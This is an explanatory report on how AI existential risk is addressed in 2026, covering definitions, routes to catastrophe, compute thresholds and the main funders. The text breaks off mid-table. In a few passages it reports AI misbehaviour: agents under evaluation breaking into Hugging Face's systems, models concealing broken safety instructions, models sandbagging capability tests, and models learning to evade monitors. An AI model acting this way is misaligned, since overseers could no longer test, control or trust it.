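# How existential risk from artificial intelligence is addressed: funding, institutions and policy in 2026

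## What counts as existential risk work, and who does it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Twenty years ago, a handful of philosophers and computer scientists worked on the subject. As of December 2026, the people working on it include grant-makers, independent research groups, safety teams inside AI companies, government testers, legislators and diplomats. Much of their work also serves ordinary ends, such as preventing fraud or making software more reliable. "AI safety" therefore covers much more than existential risk, and any estimate of the money or staff devoted to existential risk depends on which work is counted.

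### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), applied the term "existential risk" to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Because the damage must be permanent, he classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable, meaning horrible but something humanity could eventually recover from. The philosopher Toby Ord later shortened the definition to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that this definition covers unrecoverable collapse, stagnation and dystopia as well as extinction.

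It is less clear what counts as a loss of "potential". Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds several open choices, including whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by what one could expect beforehand, and whether the loss is one of expected value or of potential. These choices hardly matter for extinction, but they matter a lot for a world in which people survive under bad and apparently permanent conditions, because nobody living through its first decade could be sure the conditions were permanent.

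*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes: disruption or catastrophe from which people recover, irreversible collapse of civilization, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. Disempowerment here means that people lose meaningful influence over events and the means to regain it, which need not begin with a sudden disaster. Separating these outcomes guards against the common mistake of inferring that AI could end humanity from the plausible but much weaker claim that it could do serious harm.

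Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk, and it has no agreed minimum scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples, and treats existential risk as a subset. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a threshold of roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, with eventual recovery still possible. The California Legislature set a far lower threshold in *California SB 53* (2025), which defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company could comply with that law without doing anything specific about extinction, although some of the same precautions would probably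 help with both.

### The routes to disaster

Most of the work concerns one of three dangers: AI systems that escape human control, people who use AI for biological or cyber attacks, and small groups that use AI to take power and keep it.

Some definitions of loss of control are stricter than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, limits the term to cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors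 Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a definition close to the panel's. An AI agent that escaped its restrictions for a weekend before engineers shut it down might meet the panel's and the EU's definitions but would not meet the one used by Bengio and colleagues.

Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel divide the danger into the same three parts. A system needs the capability to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does, carrying out long plans or copying itself to new machines. It also needs a tendency to use that capability and an environment that lets it, such as one with internet access and permission to run code. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent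 to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that fitted the training data but was not the one they intended.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel concluded in September that all three conditions had come together in a real system, not just in a laboratory, but it declined to predict a severe loss of control. Bengio chaired the February review and co-chairs the panel, so the two judgements are not fully independent. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson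 (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and passed over an established remedy, corporate liability.

The two sides are closer than that title suggests, since the panel also regards neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. They disagree about whether fixing it would be enough. The answer depends on the panel's further claim that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. If that is right, better security would only delay the problem, and the way companies train agents would still have to change.

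Humans could also lose control of AI slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and others in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Tests of a single model are poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of control.

A person with bad intentions can misuse a capable AI system even if the system is not misaligned. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still limits these novices. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups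 already use AI in their cyber operations. Defenders can use the same tools, and it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

It takes more for misuse to pose an existential risk than to cause a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic by every definition above, but existential only if the survivors never recovered. Many of these cases are what Ord calls "existential risk factors", events that may not themselves destroy humanity's potential but make that outcome more likely.

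Concentration of power is the least familiar route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single country, company or person gains almost all global power, either by using automated armies or by making a temporary economic lead permanent. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how AI might make coups easier. Today, leaders need obedient soldiers and officials to seize power. A workforce of AI systems could be loyal to those leaders alone, have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or give a few people exclusive use of capabilities that nobody else can match. Such a seizure of power is existential only if it lasts. Bostrom's ten-year Reich was endurable because people could expect it to end, and the fear is that AI would remove that expectation.

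### From a research topic to a government concern

In 2005 Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first centres to study such risks, with Bostrom as director. It closed in April 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, followed in 2014 and in January 2015 published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants, with $4 million held back for later. Together these sums exceed Musk's pledge because Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a further $1,186,000.

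On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies building the technology, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

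The sentence did not commit its signatories to any spending, deadline or limit on their own models. It did give others a standard for judging them, since a global priority on the level of nuclear war should show up in budgets and laws. In November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes.

### Five kinds of response

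Funding research is the oldest response and the quickest to start. A donor can support work that has no commercial buyer, without waiting for a legislature to act. But a grant gives the donor no authority over what an AI company trains or releases, and it cannot supply experienced researchers, who are scarce in this field.

Researchers try to make systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment), work out what happens inside them (interpretability), and contain systems that might be misaligned (control). This research is the only response that could remove a cause of the danger. Bengio and colleagues still describe alignment as an open scientific problem, and some remedies backfire. For example, penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to evade the monitor. Even a method that works protects nobody until developers adopt it, and they may hesitate if it makes their products slower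 or more expensive.

Testers look for dangerous abilities and tendencies in a model before or after its public release. Their structured tests, called evaluations, are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Testers also depend on others to act on bad results.

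Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, but a company can rewrite its own framework. A law can impose penalties and remain in force when a company's management changes, though it applies only within its jurisdiction. Legislators also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first.

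Agreements between states address a fear that no national law can resolve, that restraint at home will give a rival abroad the lead. The UN panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. But an agreement binds only the governments that join it. Limits on AI would also need a way to check compliance, which is difficult when inspectors must examine software that a company or an army wants to keep secret.

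### Measuring a model by its training compute

A rule about the most capable models, known as frontier models, must identify them somehow, preferably before anyone has tested them. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was the most suitable measure then available, since it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can quantify it. The usual estimate is

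C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

The 6 is the sum of the operations in the two halves of a training step. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), running one token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, in effect a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4, for a total of 6 operations per parameter for every token. The estimate leaves out a smaller amount of computation that grows with the length of the text a model handles at once, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats it as the common approximation.

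Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so it would not cover this model. With the same number of parameters, the model would need about 83 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The formula 6ND also reproduces the result of a European Commission example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which is useful when one knows how long the chips ran but not what data they processed.

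Training compute has become a rougher guide to what a model can do since Heim and Koessler wrote. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from using more computing power while a model works on an answer. California counts the operations spent on later fine-tuning, but computing power used while answering is not training compute, so two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do.

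### Four questions for comparing the responses

A foundation, a statute and a summit declaration have little in common, so it is easy to be impressed by all of them. Asking the same four questions about each makes them easier to compare, and the 2015 grants illustrate possible answers.

Announced sums are often larger than yearly spending because they can cover several years. The $7 million announced in 2015 was to last up to three years, or roughly $2.3 million a year if the teams used the full period. It is fairer to count staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full-time work, than by headcount, because many researchers divide their time between this and other work.

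The share of the programme that concerns extreme risk depends on how strictly one counts. Among the projects that Kumar described, one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dealt with keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others studied the economic effects of AI, human control over weapons, and ways for AI systems to explain their decisions. A strict count would include little beyond the first project, while a generous one would include most of the programme. Neither count is wrong, but a percentage is meaningful only if readers know which one it uses.

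*Are the duties binding?* This depends on whether anyone outside the company can enforce them, and with what penalty. A public promise, a contract and a statute can contain the same words but have different consequences for a company that ignores them. The 2015 grants placed no duty on any AI developer.

The hardest test is whether someone has the power to stop a model, which nobody involved in the 2015 programme had. That power might belong to a company's board, a regulator or a court, and might apply before training, before release or only after harm. Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. An order to withdraw such a model after release comes too late, because no one can recall the copies.

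## Coefficient Giving and other private funders

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety work, now commits about $7 million every three days, about as much as the total research grants announced in 2015. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

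AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. It gives at least as much to global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that it has committed $4.5 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends from 2026 through 2028.

### How Coefficient Giving finds projects

Coefficient Giving's AI teams find projects in three ways, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), an account from inside the organization. First, people send in proposals, often in answer to a published call, and the staff member who investigates may help reshape them. Second, staff renew grants to past grantees and push the best of them to grow. Third, staff look for gaps, such as the need for a credible scorecard of AI companies or better technology for verifying agreements. They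 then recruit someone to found an organization to fill the gap and help the founder get started. Coefficient Giving has moved towards recruiting founders because it expects advanced AI sooner than it used to and has not received good applications for many of the gaps. Recruiting takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to make room for it.

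Staff time is now scarcer than money at Coefficient Giving. The regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, counted 217 staff there at the start of November. Of the 119 who work on grants, 43 are on AI teams. Manifund estimates that about 75 people work on AI when a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff is included. If the AI teams commit $1 billion this year, each of the 43 will handle about $23 million on average. Muehlhauser expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year and thinks $100 million is plausible.

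The organization has also reduced its internal review of grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation, to start an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. The faster process leaves fewer people in a position to catch a mistake. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post says Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looks bad in hindsight and asks for a public account of what went wrong.

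Coefficient Giving opened its search for founders to the public on 9 September 2026 with Project Tailwind. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors, and asks for people to build the equivalents for AI. Coefficient Giving also runs a network of talent scouts for the project and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

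The money comes in three sizes, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

- Pre-seed funding of $200,000 to $2 million pays for nine to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. An individual can get it without having set up a legal entity.
- Seed funding of $2 million to $20 million pays for launching an organization and running it for 18 to 36 months.
- Scale funding starts at $20 million and can exceed $200 million. It is for new organizations with exceptional founders, or for existing ones with a strong record.

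Founders whose work goes well can ask for the next size of funding after as little as three months. They may propose their own ideas instead of choosing from Coefficient Giving's list. Companies can apply if they are public-benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a business to a social purpose. Strong candidates go straight to a short pitch meeting, but Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer everyone. It automatically discards proposals that do not bear directly on catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-written.

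That filter makes Tailwind unusually strict about its subject. Coefficient Giving's call for capacity-building projects, by comparison, also covers coworking spaces, events and media. These may bring people into the field, but their effect on extinction risk is indirect and very hard to measure.

### Why its totals differ

Sources give three different figures for Coefficient Giving's AI budget. Manifund calculated a 2025 total of $409 million by adding up two funds in the public grants database. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general, lists 43 worth $85.0 million. Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI.

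Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Its description of the figure does not mention policy. Manifund notes that this is more than the database shows for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Some field-building grants could be recorded under the other fund, so the gap alone proves little.

The records for 2026 are more clearly incomplete. By the autumn, the database listed $286.9 million from the two funds for the year, yet Coefficient Giving says that it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August alone. Manifund could not find at least $240 million of this funding in the database: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research group), more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and Tsimerman's $10 million. Coefficient Giving adds many grants long after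 approving them, and it seems to move others between years or funds. The 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks.

The third figure is $1 billion for 2026. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, but it probably covers AI alone. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building, and it counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Muehlhauser had also predicted about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. These amounts are hard to reconcile with TNW's report that Alexander Berger, the chief executive, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, about half of it to GiveWell's charities. That would leave about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else.

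Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, since a commitment can cover several years, as the 2015 grants did. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a three-year, $68 million renewal, or about $23 million a year.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. His priorities include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI, and most of the fund's grants concern existential risk. Part-time outsiders recommend the grants, and there were twelve of them in 2026. The fund uses a procedure called the S-process to turn the opinions of several recommenders into a list of grants.

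Each recommender studies the applications and estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization, up to the point where more money would add nothing. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend a budget, a small amount at a time. On each turn, the money goes to the organization where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the organization has already received. The funders decide how much weight each recommender carries and make the final decisions.

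In an invented example, three recommenders with equal weight have $600,000 to distribute in steps of $100,000. A laboratory, a training school and a law project have each asked for $300,000. The table gives each recommender's scores for the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant.

| Recommender | Laboratory | School | Law project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 4 | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
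| B | 9, 5, 5 | 8, 7, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 9, 7, 5 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, with a score of 10. B also likes the laboratory best, but A has already funded its first $100,000. B scores the laboratory's second $100,000 at only 5, so B funds the school, at 8. C funds the law project, at 9. In the second round, A funds the school's second $100,000 (5) over the laboratory's (4). B chooses the school again (6) over the laboratory (5), and C chooses the law project again, at 7. The laboratory ends up with $100,000, the school with $300,000 and the law project with $200,000.

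If SFF had instead averaged the scores and always funded the highest, the laboratory and the school would have received $300,000 each. The law project would have received nothing, because its first $100,000 averages a score of 3 and the laboratory's last $100,000 averages 3.3. Taking turns protects a project that one person strongly believes in and the others would ignore. This is good for unusual ideas, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast get a bad project funded.

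In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, up from $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025. Tallinn provided $34.10 million, which was more than the $14 million to $28 million SFF had expected to distribute in total. Moskovitz joined as a second funder and provided $29.03 million. The Freedom track, one of three, received $31.22 million, though SFF had planned $2 million to $4 million for it. Another $10.40 million came through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". Judging by its name, this is an artificial participant that averages the human recommenders' scores, which would move some of the money back towards projects that most of them like.

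The round had other problems. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, wrote in September that it had caused delays, "confusion and uncertainty", and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not make it through the process. The company also asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and wrongly gave the impression that they could approve or veto grants. It now says that they only advise. In October, after publishing the results, SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

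SFF hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. One of its occasional recommenders suggested to Muehlhauser that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same without waiting for more permanent staff, and if it does not, SFF may be doing harm. Muehlhauser answers that recruiting founders takes much more time than judging applications, and that he sometimes knows unfavourable things about groups that SFF supports. This explains why new organizations need grant-makers, but it is less convincing for established groups, since he concedes that some of them are waiting only because nobody has time to look at their renewals.

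### Smaller funders

The next table gives Manifund's figures for six other funders. The 2026 figures are a mix of targets, estimates and expected grants, so they are less reliable than the 2025 figures.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $200 million (target) | Advises large donors; also runs its own Frontier AI Fund |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | Misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
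| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about $100 million (target) | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including China |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | about $20 million | Academic research on trustworthy AI |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet founded | about $45 million (first round) | Projects that a panel of evaluators selects |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | closed in August | Small grants to individuals and new projects |

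Longview has since taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its interests, including animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November. Some money also appears twice, because these funders give to one another's programmes. Through Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis and Macroscopic jointly offer about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

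Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a version of the S-process that requires less work from applicants and evaluators. Its organizers hope to eventually run a funding round every month. Its first funders included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was spending its remaining money.

The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million in total, but only 20 in 2025. Its departing managers attributed its closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. About $2.8 million of its remaining money was to go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) defends small grants by arguing that every organization large enough to receive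 a large grant once needed a small one. The new fund also expects many of its best grants to be for ideas that it would not have known to ask for, which suggests that a funder working from its own list of gaps could miss good ideas.

BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has taken over part of this role. By November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. But BlueDot itself has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which also gave BlueDot its programme for people changing careers.

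### Whether a few donors set the agenda

Critics say that so few donors pay for AI safety that their opinions decide what the field works on. Funding is concentrated, with Coefficient Giving accounting for about 72% of the 2025 donations in Manifund's table. Moskovitz also paid for 46% of SFF's 2026 main round and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons, so an applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down may find that he also finances the other funders they apply to.

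A long list of supporters can hide dependence on one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal backers of FAR.AI, a safety research group, for 2025 and calls them diverse. One of the five, Coefficient Giving, gave $28.675 million over three years in a single grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The other four may have provided useful second opinions, but FAR.AI could hardly have expanded as planned on their money alone.

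Concentrated funding does not necessarily produce a uniform agenda, and the evidence here is mixed. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post who works on amplifying human intelligence saw no sign that Coefficient Giving would be interested, but SFF set aside $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for a round on human self-enhancement. Astralis has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. A researcher with an unfashionable idea can therefore seek a modest sum elsewhere, but a group that needs $20 million has fewer alternatives. Muehlhauser acknowledges that other funders' money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's, and that some groups have funding gaps because they want more than one funder or because extra spending would not meet Coefficient Giving's standard for cost-effectiveness. That standard largely determines which groups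 can grow, because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money.

By recruiting founders, Coefficient Giving also influences which organizations exist. It could reasonably reply that somebody has to start the missing organizations. Tailwind accepts ideas from outside its list, but the same staff judge them.

Coefficient Giving's main answer is to ask for more donors. In October 2025 it argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that newcomers could support areas and organizations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. It thereby accepts part of the criticism, that good work had gone without money because of one foundation's circumstances. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If new donors mostly follow its recommendations, the field will have more sources of money but not many more independent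 judgements about how to use it.

Berger also defends philanthropy as a stopgap. He told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments will not build guardrails as quickly and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. That is a good reason for private funders to pay for safety work now, but not for one foundation to choose most of that work.

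Another worry is that the donors profit from the companies they want others to scrutinize. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and, according to Manifund, expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027. An investor might hesitate to back a policy that would hurt its holdings. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a standard practice of immediately donating any shares from these investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

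The arrangement removes a real conflict of interest, but only for the organization's future investments, not for the donors' other wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash in AI shares would also shrink the budget for safety. Giving away shares also does not change who chooses the grants, so the complaint about agenda-setting still applies.

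Moskovitz and Tuna had also invested early in Anthropic, and moved that stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not tell the New York Times which nonprofit, according to the article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz once attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. When the company went public in November 2026, he called on it and its competitors to "slow down and stop racing", but although he is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, he has no power to make any AI company do so.

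## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic shareholders as funders

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and is, on paper, the richest charity in the United States. Together, the Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic could give away far more than Coefficient Giving ever has. But most of their wealth is in shares of the two companies, and very little of it has gone to AI safety grants.

### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives

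OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business and a stake of about 26%. The Foundation's tax filing puts its holdings at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that is equity and $26.8 billion is rights to OpenAI shares. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

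During 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, and Manifund counts none of that money as AI safety funding. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

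A billion dollars is a lot for a new grant-maker, but it is 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. An ordinary American private foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. It has no such minimum, according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*.

The OpenAI Foundation has three main programmes: life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience". The AI resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of it concerns extreme risk. In June 2026 the Foundation said that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. Manifund could find no list of these grants on 1 November. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much went to alignment research and how much to other work, such as protecting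 hospitals from hackers.

The Foundation has been more open about its other work. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists all 163 community nonprofits that share a $50 million fund. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives examples of the projects that will receive more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The Foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

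If the $130 million is all the Foundation commits to AI resilience this year, the programme will get about 13% of the $1 billion. Manifund expects $250 million from the Foundation for AI safety in 2026. Either sum would make the Foundation one of the field's largest funders. Yet Manifund could find only three publicly named staff on the AI resilience team, and no way to apply for an AI safety grant. In September Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board. He may push for more spending on alignment, but the Foundation has not announced an increase.

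### Who holds Anthropic's charitable shares

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its stock market listing at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Nearly all of the money raised went to the company. The listing matters for charity because it gave the shares a market price and will eventually let their owners sell them.

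Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company as of 30 June, into its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a wholly owned company with no timetable for giving anything away. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half, which would next happen at about $124.50 a share.

About half of Anthropic's employees have joined its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share from newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which Anthropic would add about $53 billion at a price of $95 a share.

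The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, so the pledge at the listing price comes to

7 × 240 million × 80% × $83 = $112 billion.

No one could enforce the pledge, because Anthropic's listing documents call such promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders would lose little power by honoring it, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A company that the founders own holds this share, so they can give away their ordinary shares and keep those votes, although a separate trust elects most of the board.

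### From a share to a grant

Pledged shares can't fund anything until their owners can sell or donate them. Most Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing, until about mid-May 2027. The founders must wait up to a year, although some of their shares could become available after about 180 days. OpenAI had not yet listed in October, when Olson (2026) predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two listings would create the world's largest charitable organizations.

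Many donors then put the shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice. The donor can take the tax deduction immediately but wait years to choose which charities receive the money, because the law sets no annual minimum for grants from these accounts.

AI safety groups must also compete with other causes for donors' money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. Anthropic's own giving so far offers AI safety groups little reason for confidence. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to fellowships that help nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI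 safeguards, but as political spending rather than charity.

### The $370 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of all this wealth comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026, Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three sources. She took 26% of OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, or about $220 billion, for the Foundation. For Anthropic's founders, she assumed that they owned 13% of a $900 billion company and would give away 80% of that, which makes about $90 billion. She allowed $60 billion for Anthropic's employees. The total is $370 billion, and if the donors spend 10% of it a year:

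$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year.

Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, they would spend about $111 billion annually, which she rounds to $100 billion. Americans give roughly $600 billion a year to all causes.

Anthropic's listing makes it possible to update her figures. The November column below uses Anthropic's closing share price on 23 November, $87.64, and keeps her estimate for the OpenAI Foundation.

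| Source | Ransohoff, May 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $118 billion |
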